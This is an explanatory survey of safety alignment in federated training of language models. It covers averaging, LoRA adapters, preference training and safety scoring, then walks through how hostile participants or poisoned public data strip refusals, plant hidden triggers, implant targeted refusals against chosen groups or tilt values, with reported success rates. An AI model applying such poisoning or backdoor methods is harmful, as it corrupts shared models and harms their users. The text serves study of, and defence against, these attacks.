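# Safety alignment in federated learning with untrusted participants

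## How alignment training works when the data stays with its owners

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change to a central party, which merges the changes into a new version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for mobile phones, which hold messages and photographs too private or too bulky to upload to a data centre. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, including the late stage of training in which a model learns to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, a tendency called safety alignment.

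If the examples that teach a model to refuse are spread across many owners, nobody sees all of them. Some owners may be careless about what their data contains, some may be hostile, and some may disagree about what the model should refuse. The 2016 method did not address these problems. McMahan and colleagues wrote that it still needed "some trust of the server", and they left participants that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work.

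The coordinator sends a shared model to the participants, which keep their own data and train the model on it. Each participant then sends back an update, which is the change in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the coordinator merges these updates. Most papers call participants "clients" and the coordinator the "server".

### One training round

Developers usually build a chat model in three stages, as Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, describe. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model general knowledge. Instruction tuning then teaches it to follow requests, and a last stage trains it on judgements about which of two answers is better. Pre-training often takes more computing power than a participant has, so OpenFedLLM, their software framework for federated training of language models, starts from a pre-trained model and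 distributes the other two stages. One round goes as follows:

1. The coordinator sends the current shared model to the participants it has picked for the round.
2. Each of them trains its copy for a few steps on its own data.
3. Each sends its update to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator merges the updates, and the result is the shared model for the next round.

The general-purpose experiment by Ye and colleagues had 20 participants, and the coordinator drew two at random each round. Those two each trained for ten steps, and the run lasted 200 rounds. Drawing only a few participants saves effort, and McMahan and colleagues found that adding more to a round brought diminishing returns beyond a certain point.

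The standard rule for the fourth step is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It takes the mean of the returned models, weighted by the amount of data behind each:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S^t} p_k\,\theta_k^{t},\qquad p_k=\frac{n_k}{\sum_{i\in S^t} n_i}$$

Here $\theta_k^t$ denotes the parameters that participant $k$ returns in round $t$, $S^t$ the group drawn in that round, and $n_k$ the number of examples participant $k$ holds. Since the weights add up to one, averaging the models is the same as adding the average update to the old shared model.

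Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often produces a bad model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. In every FedAvg round, the participants' networks start from the same parameters because the coordinator has just sent everyone the same model.

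A small example shows what the rule does when participants pull in different directions. Suppose that one number measured a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that ten participants held equal amounts of data. Seven of them train on examples that push the number up by 1, and three on examples that push it down by 2. The merged change is

$$\frac{7\times(+1)+3\times(-2)}{10}=+0.1$$

Without the three, the round would have added 1. With them, the merged change still goes in the majority's direction but is a tenth as large. If each of the three held twice as much data as each of the seven, its change would get twice the weight, and the merged change would be −5/13, or about −0.38.

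When participants are selected at random, individual rounds vary around this average. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) drew three of ten participants each round in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. Of the 120 possible draws, 35 include none of the three dissenters and raise the number by 1, 63 include one and leave it unchanged, 21 include two and lower it by 1, and one includes all three and lowers it by 2. The mean over all draws is again +0.1, but nearly one round in five lowers the number, and the last round before release may be one of those.

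Refusal in a real model depends on many parameters at once, rather than on a single dial, and need not change in proportion to them. The example therefore illustrates only the arithmetic of the merge. The coordinator cannot see the data behind each contribution by merging them.

### Small updates: LoRA

A model with 6.7 billion parameters fills about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is a lot to send back and forth 200 times. Federated projects therefore tend to use low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the pre-trained parameters and to train a small correction beside them. Where the model has a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

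$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k},\quad r\ll\min(d,k)$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original at first. The rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be, and Hu and colleagues found that very low ranks are often enough. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, rank 4 cut the file for one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

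A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while its two factors at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total. Sixty-four such pairs of factors hold 4.194 million numbers, which is the size of the LoRA adapter that participants in the OpenFedLLM alignment runs sent each round. That is 0.06 per cent of the base model's 6,738 million parameters.

When the coordinator averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, the product of the two averages generally differs from the average of the products. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, and one participant sends $B=1$ and $A=1$ while another sends $B=-1$ and $A=-1$. Both corrections equal $+1$, but the averages of $A$ and $B$ are both zero, so the merged correction is zero too. A common starting point keeps real adapters from drifting that far apart early on, but the merge can still lose part of a correction that honest participants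 agree on.

### What the participants train on

In instruction tuning, each example is a request together with the answer that the model should give. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

The loss is low when the model gives each successive token of the answer a high probability. Training raises those probabilities whatever the answer contains, so whether the model learns to refuse politely or to give instructions for building a weapon depends entirely on the data.

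Ye, Chai and colleagues sort examples into three types by request and answer. An aligned example pairs a harmful request with a harmless answer, typically a refusal. A normal example pairs an everyday request with a helpful answer. An unaligned example pairs a harmful request with an answer that complies. Ideally, the participants hold only aligned and normal examples. The scheme has no name for an everyday request that is refused, although a participant with many such examples would make the shared model less useful.

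Writing example answers takes a lot of work, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. A preference pair is a request with two answers, one of them marked as better. If the request is harmful, the better answer is usually a refusal and the worse one complies.

The older way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, a separate network that scores each answer. Its designers assume that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when $y_w$ scores one point higher. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from a fixed reference model, usually the model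 as it stood after instruction tuning. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ye, Wang and colleagues judged it awkward for federated projects because it has two stages, can be unstable, and takes a lot of resources to restart across many participants when a run fails.

They chose direct preference optimization (DPO) instead. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had shown how to do without the separate reward model. Their starting point was a known result: the model $\pi$ that best satisfies the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Turning this around expresses the score through the model itself:

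$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the request. It drops out as soon as one compares two answers to the same request, and what remains is a loss that needs only the preference pairs and the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_w)-\beta\,g(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

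Here $g(y)$ is the gain of an answer $y$. It is positive if the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if the probability is lower. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all preference pairs.

The loss falls as the model moves probability towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Before training, the two models are identical, so both gains are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly carry the most weight in each training step. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

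The loss depends only on the difference between the two gains, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely, provided that the rejected one's likelihood falls more. The formula also assumes that the label on each pair is correct. In a federated version, the round stays the same and each participant minimises this loss on its own pairs.

### How researchers score safety

Researchers usually test safety by giving the trained model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how often it answers safely. Ye, Chai and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and scored the answers in several ways. Their Rule score uses string matching to check each answer for stock refusal phrases. MD-Judge is a language model that classifies a request and its answer together as safe or unsafe. They also report the output of a reward model trained on human judgements.

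These scoring methods can give very different results. In runs without any hostile participant, a model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, scored 79.04 per cent on Rule, which uses string matching, and 43.27 per cent on MD-Judge, a classifier. A model trained on a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat, scored 82.88 and 66.15 per cent. The two models look almost equally safe under string matching but differ by more than 20 points under the classifier. String matching can misjudge a response if the model apologises and then complies in the next sentence, or if it declines in words that are not on the list. A classifier also makes mistakes, and its judgments depend on its training data. Scores from the same method can be compared with each other, but a safety rate means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

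Many papers on attacks instead report an attack success rate, which usually means the share of harmful requests that the model answers rather than refuses. With the same requests and the same scorer, this is 100 per cent minus the safety score. For the WildChat model it would be about 21 per cent by Rule and 57 per cent by MD-Judge. Some attacks plant a hidden trigger, a phrase or situation that switches on the bad behaviour. For these attacks the rate may cover only requests that contain the trigger, so the definition needs checking in each paper.

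A model that refused everything would pass all of these tests, so researchers also measure helpfulness. They often use MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which a strong language model grades the answers on a scale up to ten. Ye, Chai and colleagues used only the first turn, on which the LMSYS-Chat model scored 4.19 and the WildChat model 4.75. These modest scores come from a lightly trained 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and results from it may not carry over unchanged to much stronger models.

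### Why anyone would distribute alignment data

Developers normally collect all the examples in one place, which is simpler. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) argue in *Vision Paper* that this habit rests on an assumption nobody has properly examined, and that distributed training should become the default.

Jiang and colleagues begin their case for federated training with privacy law. A clinician who rates a model's answer to a diagnostic question may reveal something about a patient, and a lawyer's rating may reflect privileged advice. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data an organisation may collect and what it may use them for, and the American health-privacy law HIPAA covers ratings that arise in medical care. Jiang and colleagues concede that compliance depends on details such as consent and de-identification, but they still call federated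 training "architecturally compliant". That claim is too strong, because the updates participants send can also carry private information. McMahan and colleagues had already pointed out that, for a simple model of word use, an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Jiang and colleagues propose adding noise to the updates and using secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the coordinator learn only the sum of the updates. These measures help protect privacy but leave the coordinator with less to inspect.

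Jiang and colleagues also argue that federated training could make alignment data more representative. Central annotation relies on people whom a company can recruit, pay and supervise, and the resulting data over-represents English-speaking, Western and well-off annotators. They imagine a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh contributing its own judgements without giving up control of them. This is the most attractive part of their argument, but plain FedAvg would help such contributors less than they suggest. FedAvg weights participants by how much data they hold, so a clinic with 500 preference pairs in a federation holding 100,000 would have half a per cent of the influence.

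Their argument from scale is weaker. New participants bring data and computing power, but the claim that the burden of central annotation grows faster than linearly with its scope is unsourced, and their figures for communication traffic are inconsistent. In one place, LoRA at rank 16 cuts the traffic for a 7-billion-parameter model about 2,000-fold; in another, it leaves 168 million parameters to send each round, a 42-fold cut. They also argue that distribution makes training more robust because a hostile participant can influence only its own contribution, but in the example above, three hostile contributions out of ten cancelled nine tenths of the progress.

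Jiang and colleagues accept that central alignment works now, but argue that the conditions it depends on are passing: regulators are bringing more cases against AI companies, models are entering regulated professions, and the need for annotation keeps growing. Because research infrastructure takes years to build, they say work on distributed alignment should start before the central approach fails. This is a fair reason to do the research now, but it does not establish that distributed alignment would work as well, and their own experiment does not support that claim. In a test with 120 preference pairs and five simulated participants, a 16-million-parameter model trained on pooled data ranked about 67 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly, and every distributed variant did worse. They present the test as a demonstration of certain effects and explicitly do not claim readiness for deployment.

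The OpenFedLLM experiments give better evidence that federation can improve a model, though they test ordinary tasks rather than refusals. On four tests of financial sentiment, a model trained with FedAvg across 50 participants reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.795, against 0.713 for a participant training alone. In another run, four participants brought data on general requests, mathematics, code and finance. The merged model had the best average rank, but the finance participant's own model beat it on finance, by 0.834 to 0.805. These experiments compare federation with training alone, which is the relevant alternative for an organisation that cannot legally pool its data, but not for a developer who can.

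### Who does this now

*Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) describes LoRA as a standard way to adapt large models and its combination with FedAvg as broadly applicable. Much of the current work on federated fine-tuning aims to make it more efficient or to apply it to particular tasks. In *FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026), participants send only one of the two sets of adapter matrices they train, which cuts communication by a factor of up to 7.8 with similar performance. *FeDecider* (2026) uses federated LoRA for product recommendation across domains.

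A smaller group of papers deals with preferences. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways of combining feedback from different groups and finds that the choice affects how well the worst-off group is served. *FIRM* (2025) has each participant balance objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness during local training. Its impact statement acknowledges that malicious actors could in theory invert the mechanism that enforces safety. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, criticises existing decentralised methods as resource-intensive and highly sensitive to differences between participants. To address such differences, *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) fits reward models to each participant instead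 of relying on a single aligned model.

Companies have also built tools. In 2024, Ye, Chai and colleagues listed industrial software for federated training of language models from several suppliers, including FedML and the chip maker Nvidia. This software could run such a project, but none of these works describes a production system that aligns a language model on the preferences of parties its operator does not trust. A company could operate one without publishing a paper about it, so such systems may exist. The published evidence so far comes from experiments in which one research team plays every part, including the hostile participants.

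## What careless and hostile participants can do to the shared model

Before choosing a defence, a coordinator has to decide which parties it distrusts and what they can do. Security researchers call these assumptions a threat model. An attack that needs three hostile participants out of ten may be an obvious concern for an app that anyone can install but unlikely among ten hospitals bound by contract.

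### Choosing a threat model

A careless participant has harmful examples in its data without knowing it, while a malicious one chooses its data or its update to change the shared model. A self-interested participant wants a working model that favours its interests. A retailer, for instance, could rate answers higher when they mention its products. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a paper on federated question-answering systems, reports that researchers have already planted covert advertisements in language models. The participant's motive doesn't affect the merge, since training on the same example produces the same update whether the participant included it by accident or on purpose.

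Attackers also differ in what they control. Ye and colleagues, whose WildChat and LMSYS-Chat scores appeared above, let attackers train on any data but otherwise have them follow the procedure. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) give attackers full control of local training, including the loss function and learning rate, and let them drop out of any round. Inspecting the data could in principle expose an attack that relies only on bad examples, but it offers no protection against a manipulated update, which need not correspond to any dataset.

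The number of attackers is hard to determine because FedAvg treats three hostile organisations the same as one organisation that has registered three times. Ye and colleagues count each attacker as one participant, but *FedGraph* (2026), a paper on defending federated fine-tuning against hidden triggers, allows for an attacker that controls several participants and chooses which updates to upload. Gaining control of several participants takes real effort in a closed consortium, but in an open project it may take only a few extra accounts.

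A participant can also gain influence by overstating how many examples it holds, because FedAvg weights participants by that number and the coordinator usually relies on them to report it. If nine participants hold 500 examples each and a tenth claims 5,000, the tenth gets about 53 per cent of the weight. The main experiments on refusals do not test this, because every participant in them holds 500 examples.

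An attacker may not be a participant. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assume that every participant and the coordinator are honest. Their adversary plants poisoned examples in public or crowd-sourced data that participants later train on. They cite earlier work that put the cost of doing this at no more than 100 dollars.

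The coordinator may also be an attacker. Al Mamun and colleagues assume that it follows the protocol, as does most of this literature. Researchers have shown that private training sentences can be reconstructed from the gradients (the raw corrections computed during training) that participants share, even when they train only small adapters. According to *When the Aggregator Cheats*, which does not assume an honest coordinator, a malicious one can use such leaked text to plant a hidden trigger in the model it hands out. With plain FedAvg, participants cannot confirm that the model they receive is the true average. Jiang and colleagues list who controls the server as an open problem.

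### Four kinds of harm

The attacks in this literature aim at four different outcomes:

- Lost refusals: the model answers harmful requests that it should decline.
- Hidden triggers: the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.
- Planted refusals: the model declines harmless requests on a topic that the attacker chose.
- Tilted values: the model answers, but its judgement on contested questions leans the attacker's way.

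A coordinator that runs only a standard test with harmful requests will detect lost refusals but miss a hidden trigger unless the test happens to include it. A model with planted refusals or tilted values can still score high on this test.

### Lost refusals

Ye and colleagues trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on the pre-trained Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, for 100 rounds. Seven of the ten participants held conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, and the other three held only unaligned data. Each participant had 500 examples. In each round, the coordinator drew three participants, and each of them trained for ten steps. The unaligned data came either from BeaverTails, a public dataset of answers that people marked as safe or unsafe, or from MaliciousGen, which the researchers generated with an off-the-shelf language model.

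The table gives each score without and with the attack. Rule is the string-matching score, MD-Judge is the classifier score, and helpfulness is the first-turn MT-Bench score out of ten.

| Honest data | Hostile data | Rule (%) | MD-Judge (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 82.88 → 49.81 | 66.15 → 25.96 | 4.19 → 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 82.88 → 43.27 | 66.15 → 11.35 | 4.19 → 4.19 |
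| WildChat | BeaverTails | 79.04 → 38.65 | 43.27 → 12.31 | 4.75 → 4.54 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 79.04 → 30.58 | 43.27 → 5.78 | 4.75 → 4.40 |

With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the MD-Judge score fell by 40 percentage points, or 61 per cent of its starting value. The abstract's claim that the attack can reduce the safety rate "by 70%" must refer to a relative drop, since the largest drop in the table is 54.8 percentage points. Relative drops in MD-Judge range from 61 to 87 per cent, and the closest to the abstract's figure is the 72 per cent drop with WildChat and BeaverTails.

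The generated data did more damage than the human-annotated data in both comparisons. Two other language models also produced effective attack data, so a shortage of harmful examples would only briefly delay an attacker.

Helpfulness barely moved in the LMSYS-Chat runs and fell somewhat in the WildChat runs. Users who ask ordinary questions would have little reason to suspect that anything had changed.

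Larger federations were no more resistant to the attack. Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 and 100 participants, keeping the hostile share at 30 per cent. The MD-Judge score fell from 55.96 to 11.35 with 50 participants and from 54.62 to 9.42 with 100, while helpfulness dropped by about 0.3. In a further run, the honest participants' data was half general conversations and half programming examples. The attack lowered the MD-Judge score from 42.12 to 7.50, and the model solved 14.63 per cent of programming problems at the first attempt, down from 17.07 per cent. That difference is four problems out of 164, too few to conclude that the attack harmed the model's programming.

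### How the damage grows with the share of attackers

All of those runs had 30 per cent hostile participants. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, varied the share from zero to half. They kept the ten participants, 500 examples each, three participants per round and 100 rounds, but used two newer models, Meta's Llama3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. These are their results with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the hostile data:

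| Hostile participants | Llama3.1-8B, Rule (%) | Llama3.1-8B, MD-Judge (%) | Llama3.1-8B, helpfulness | Qwen2.5-7B, MD-Judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.77 | 75.77 | 2.72 | 96.15 |
| 20% | 60.77 | 20.77 | 3.18 | 66.92 |
| 30% | 51.73 | 14.81 | 3.18 | 44.23 |
| 40% | 43.27 | 7.31 | 3.28 | 39.81 |
| 50% | 45.77 | 7.69 | 3.34 | 24.42 |

For Llama3.1-8B, the first two attackers did most of the damage. The MD-Judge score fell 55 points as the hostile share of participants rose from zero to 20 per cent, and only 13 more as it rose to 50 per cent. The coordinator draws three of the ten participants each round, so when two are hostile, 56 of the 120 possible draws contain no attacker. Nearly half the rounds were therefore likely to be entirely honest, yet the model still ended up answering most harmful requests unsafely.

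Qwen2.5-7B lost safety more slowly, dropping 29 points at 20 per cent and 72 at 50 per cent. Its advantage shrank when the honest examples came from WildChat and the hostile ones from MaliciousGen, where two attackers lowered its safety score from 95.77 to 32.31.

With LMSYS-Chat, the helpfulness score of Llama3.1-8B rose as attackers joined, though with WildChat it mostly declined. A coordinator that monitored only helpfulness could have mistaken the attacked LMSYS-Chat model for an improvement.

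Small differences in the table mean little. Tao and colleagues report a separate run without attackers for each hostile dataset, although these runs do not use the dataset. The paired runs differ by up to 2.5 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise, so the slight rise in the MD-Judge score when the hostile share goes from 40 to 50 per cent does not show a recovery. A more serious limitation is that the table has no results for hostile shares between zero and 20 per cent, so it does not show whether Llama3.1-8B would have tolerated one hostile participant in ten, or one in a hundred.

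### Safety lost and safety never learned

Ye and colleagues began with a pre-trained model that had not yet been through safety training, so these drops don't measure a loss of safety it already had. Anything the model learned about refusing came mostly from refusals scattered through the honest participants' conversations during the federated rounds. The attackers pushed the model towards compliance, and they also took up places in the federation that would otherwise have supplied more of those refusals. The final score combines both effects.

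Training on honest participants' data can still produce an unsafe model. In the WildChat run without hostile participants, MD-Judge rated more than half of the answers to harmful requests unsafe. Replacing half of the LMSYS-Chat examples with programming examples lowered the safety score without attackers from 66.15 to 42.12.

Al Mamun and colleagues measured the effect of missing safety data by fine-tuning Llama2-7B in a federation of ten honest participants, once without safety examples and once with about 15 among each participant's 500 examples, or about 3 per cent. The MD-Judge safety score was 38.5 without the safety examples and 95 with them, while helpfulness was almost the same. Even with no attacker, leaving out safety data lowered the score by 56.5 points, as much as the worst attack in the study by Ye and colleagues.

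If the coordinator starts from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, hostile participants would have to undo existing training, and the published drops in safety scores do not show how many participants that would take. The coordinator also cannot count on the earlier training to survive. Al Mamun and colleagues, citing previous work, assume that fine-tuning weakens safety training however well aligned the model was at the start. To distinguish removing existing safety training from preventing a model from learning it, researchers would have to run the same attack on the pre-trained and chat versions of one model and score both before the first round.

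### Planted refusals

An attacker can also exploit refusal, the behavior that honest participants are trying to teach the model. Al Mamun and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or from a chosen group, but to answer everything else. Their targets were men, the Democratic Party in the United States, gamers and lawyers. In the federated version, ten participants fine-tuned Llama2-7B for 30 rounds, with all ten taking part in every round.

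When 10 per cent of participants were malicious and used only bad data, the merged model refused an average of 58.75 per cent of requests about the four targets. The rate rose to 66.25 per cent when they also manipulated their local training. The paper's figure of "below 10%" comes from the same conditions but measures refusals on unrelated topics, so it shows that the attack was narrow, not that it failed to plant the refusals.

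When two of ten participants were malicious and targeted the Democratic Party, the model refused 95 per cent of requests on that topic if they used bad data and 98 per cent if they manipulated their updates. Refusal rates on other topics were 13 and 2 per cent respectively, so manipulating updates was both more effective and more precise. MD-Judge safety scores were 92.5 and 90, compared with 95 in the federation without attackers, and helpfulness stayed within 0.05 of its original value, so a coordinator could release such a model with good scores on both measures.

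Why should refusals be so easy to plant? Al Mamun and colleagues measure the size of a behavioural change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. If a model refuses a request with probability $p$ and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability $\alpha$, the smallest possible change is

$$D(\alpha\,\|\,p)=\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

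Suppose a model refuses 5 per cent of the time and an attacker wants it to refuse 90 per cent of the time. The required change, measured as KL divergence, is about 2.4 nats. If the attacker instead wants the same rate for a rare kind of answer that the model gives once in a thousand times, the change is about 5.9 nats, and it is larger still if the attacker also cares which answer of that kind the model gives. A model with safety training already refuses some requests, so the attacker only has to extend that behaviour to new ones.

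The paper's formal statement is too strong, because it treats the extra change needed to shape the new answers as sufficient by itself to make refusal the smaller change. If the model already leans towards the new answer and hardly ever refuses, teaching it to refuse can take a larger change. But the paper's experiment supports the typical case. On the same 100 requests, teaching Llama2-7B to refuse took smaller parameter changes than teaching it unfamiliar answers.

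Planted refusals can make a service that depends on the model discriminate against some of its users. Al Mamun and colleagues built a medical assistant on a model trained on data in which 1 per cent of examples were poisoned. It declined 23 per cent of questions from patients listed as South Asian and very few of the same questions from others. In a similar test, a tool for screening job applications rejected 27 per cent of suitable candidates from Stanford University, but only 2 per cent when the same CVs named a different university. The researchers poisoned both models in ordinary central training, so the tests do not measure how easily a participant in a federation could cause the same result.

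### Hidden triggers

Zhao and colleagues studied hidden triggers in a federation with no malicious participants. Ten participants fine-tuned Llama-2-7B or Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from an earlier Llama, on collections of factual questions. Some examples paired a trigger word with an output chosen by an adversary. When 10 per cent of all training data was poisoned in this way, the merged model gave that output for 93 to nearly 100 per cent of questions containing the trigger. One trigger was the word "Firstly", which users could easily type by chance.

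Much less poisoned data was needed when every participant held some. When 2 per cent of each participant's data was poisoned, the trigger worked more than 70 per cent of the time. From 6 per cent upwards, the success rate levelled off near 95 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary questions dropped only slightly.

The researchers then fixed the poisoned share at 10 per cent of each affected participant's data and varied the number of participants affected. The trigger worked less than 1 per cent of the time when one in ten participants was affected, and more than 60 per cent of the time when four in ten were.

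Zhao and colleagues explain the build-up by splitting each affected participant's update into parts:

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{trigger}}+\varepsilon_k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the trigger in the update and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. The noise differs between participants and tends to cancel in the average, while the trigger parts point in roughly the same direction and add up. If a share $\rho$ of equally weighted participants is affected, the trigger's weight in the merged update is about $\rho\lambda$.

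Spreading 2 per cent poison across all ten participants worked at least as well as giving 10 per cent to four of them, even though the latter is twice as much poison overall. This suggests that $\lambda$ does not simply grow in proportion to the amount of poison, since then only the total would matter. A plausible reason is that a participant's model learns a trigger from a few examples and more examples add little. If so, a small amount of bad data in a popular public source could be worse than one heavily contaminated participant, and each participant would have less to notice in its own records.

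These results come from factual question answering, where a successful trigger replaces the answer with a fixed output. They do not show that a trigger could as easily make a model trained to refuse give dangerous instructions. *FedGraph* still describes the effect of hidden triggers on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

### Tilted values

There is least evidence on whether participants can bias the shared model's values. Ye and colleagues and Tao and colleagues score answers to harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues count fixed outputs. Al Mamun and colleagues come closest to measuring biased values, because they also report how much more often the model answered other groups than the targeted one. With 10 per cent malicious participants, the gap was about 49 points, or about 60 when those participants manipulated their training. But this measure only covers whom the model answers,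 so it would not detect a model that answers everybody and favours one party's policies.

Al Mamun and colleagues reasonably study refusals instead of slanted answers, because anyone can tell whether a model refused, but people disagree about what counts as biased content. The coordinator has the same difficulty when judging participants' updates. Jiang and colleagues accept that a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker that injects misinformation may send updates that look alike. Measuring an attack success rate requires agreement on what counts as an attack, which may be why nobody reports one here.

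### Do federated systems degrade gracefully?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that distributed systems degrade gracefully, whereas central ones collapse. They argue that a hostile participant can influence only its own contribution, and that robust merging rules can limit even this. None of the five conditions in their experiment included an attack, so the claim has to be tested on other people's results.

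Degradation could reasonably be called graceful if the loss stays roughly proportional to the share of hostile participants. By that standard, Llama3.1-8B should have kept 80 per cent of its MD-Judge score of 75.77, or about 61, with 20 per cent attackers, but it scored 20.77. Qwen2.5-7B came closer at that share, scoring 66.92 when a proportional loss would have left it at 77. With 50 per cent attackers, it scored 24.42 instead of 48. In the planted-refusal experiment, a tenth of the participants determined the model's behaviour on more than half of the targeted requests.

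Each participant controls only its own update, but every participant and every user receives the merged model. The next round starts from that model, so honest participants spend part of their training undoing earlier damage, if their data is relevant to it. Often it may not be, because few ordinary conversations contain requests for dangerous instructions, and general training data may barely mention the topic an attacker has chosen. On such topics, honest updates may do very little to offset a small group's changes when the updates are averaged, however large the honest majority is.

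Some evidence favours Jiang and colleagues. The hidden trigger had almost no effect when only one participant in ten held poisoned data. Al Mamun and colleagues also attacked Llama2-7B in central training, where poisoning 2 per cent of the data produced a 68 per cent refusal rate on the targets. In their federation, the rate was 59 per cent when 10 per cent of participants were malicious and used poisoned data. Averaging may well have diluted the attack, although the two set-ups differed in amount of data and length of training. However, a central developer can read the poisoned examples and remove them, while a coordinator receives only the updates made from them.

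A fair test would train one model on pooled data and another in a federation, with the same bad examples in both, and raise the share of bad examples in small steps from zero. Jiang and colleagues propose a benchmark that would make, for example, 10 per cent of participants malicious and report the results of the honest ones. That share is between zero and 20 per cent, a range where Tao and colleagues have no measurements of lost refusals and where a coordinator that vets its participants would hope to operate.

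## Screening the data where it is kept

The coordinator cannot read the participants' data, but it can send them a filter to run on their own machines before training. Zhu, Chen and colleagues built such a filter in *FedDetox* (2026) for small language models on phones and similar devices. It is meant to prevent the damage done by careless participants, which they call unintended data poisoning. The harmful examples might come from old chat logs, unfiltered web text or saved attempts to trick a chatbot.

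### Building the filter

Safety classifiers already exist, but the good ones are large. Llama Guard 3-8B, Meta's model for labelling requests and answers as safe or unsafe, has more than five times as many parameters as the model that Zhu and colleagues wanted to train. They therefore used distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher. Their student was MobileBERT, a language model with 25 million parameters, about 1/320 the size of Llama Guard. It learned from over 14,000 examples, 40 per cent of them harmful, by minimising

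$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_s/T)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_t/T)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y,z_s)$$

Here $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the raw scores of the student and teacher, which softmax turns into probabilities. The first term is small when the two models give similar probabilities, and the second is small when the student gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, so the student can learn more about how close each case was. For example, if the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 98 per cent, this falls to about 88 per cent at $T=2$. The second term matters most where the teacher is wrong. When Llama Guard missed a harmful example, the researchers labelled it unsafe themselves.

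### One record through the filter

The coordinator sends the finished filter to every participant. Suppose one participant's chat log contains a request for a letter to frighten a neighbour into moving out. The log holds two answers: a threatening letter, which the user marked as better, and a suggestion to talk to the neighbour.

1. The filter takes the request alone, without the answers, and returns a probability that it is unsafe, say 0.93.
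2. The participant's software compares this score with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, it flags the record.
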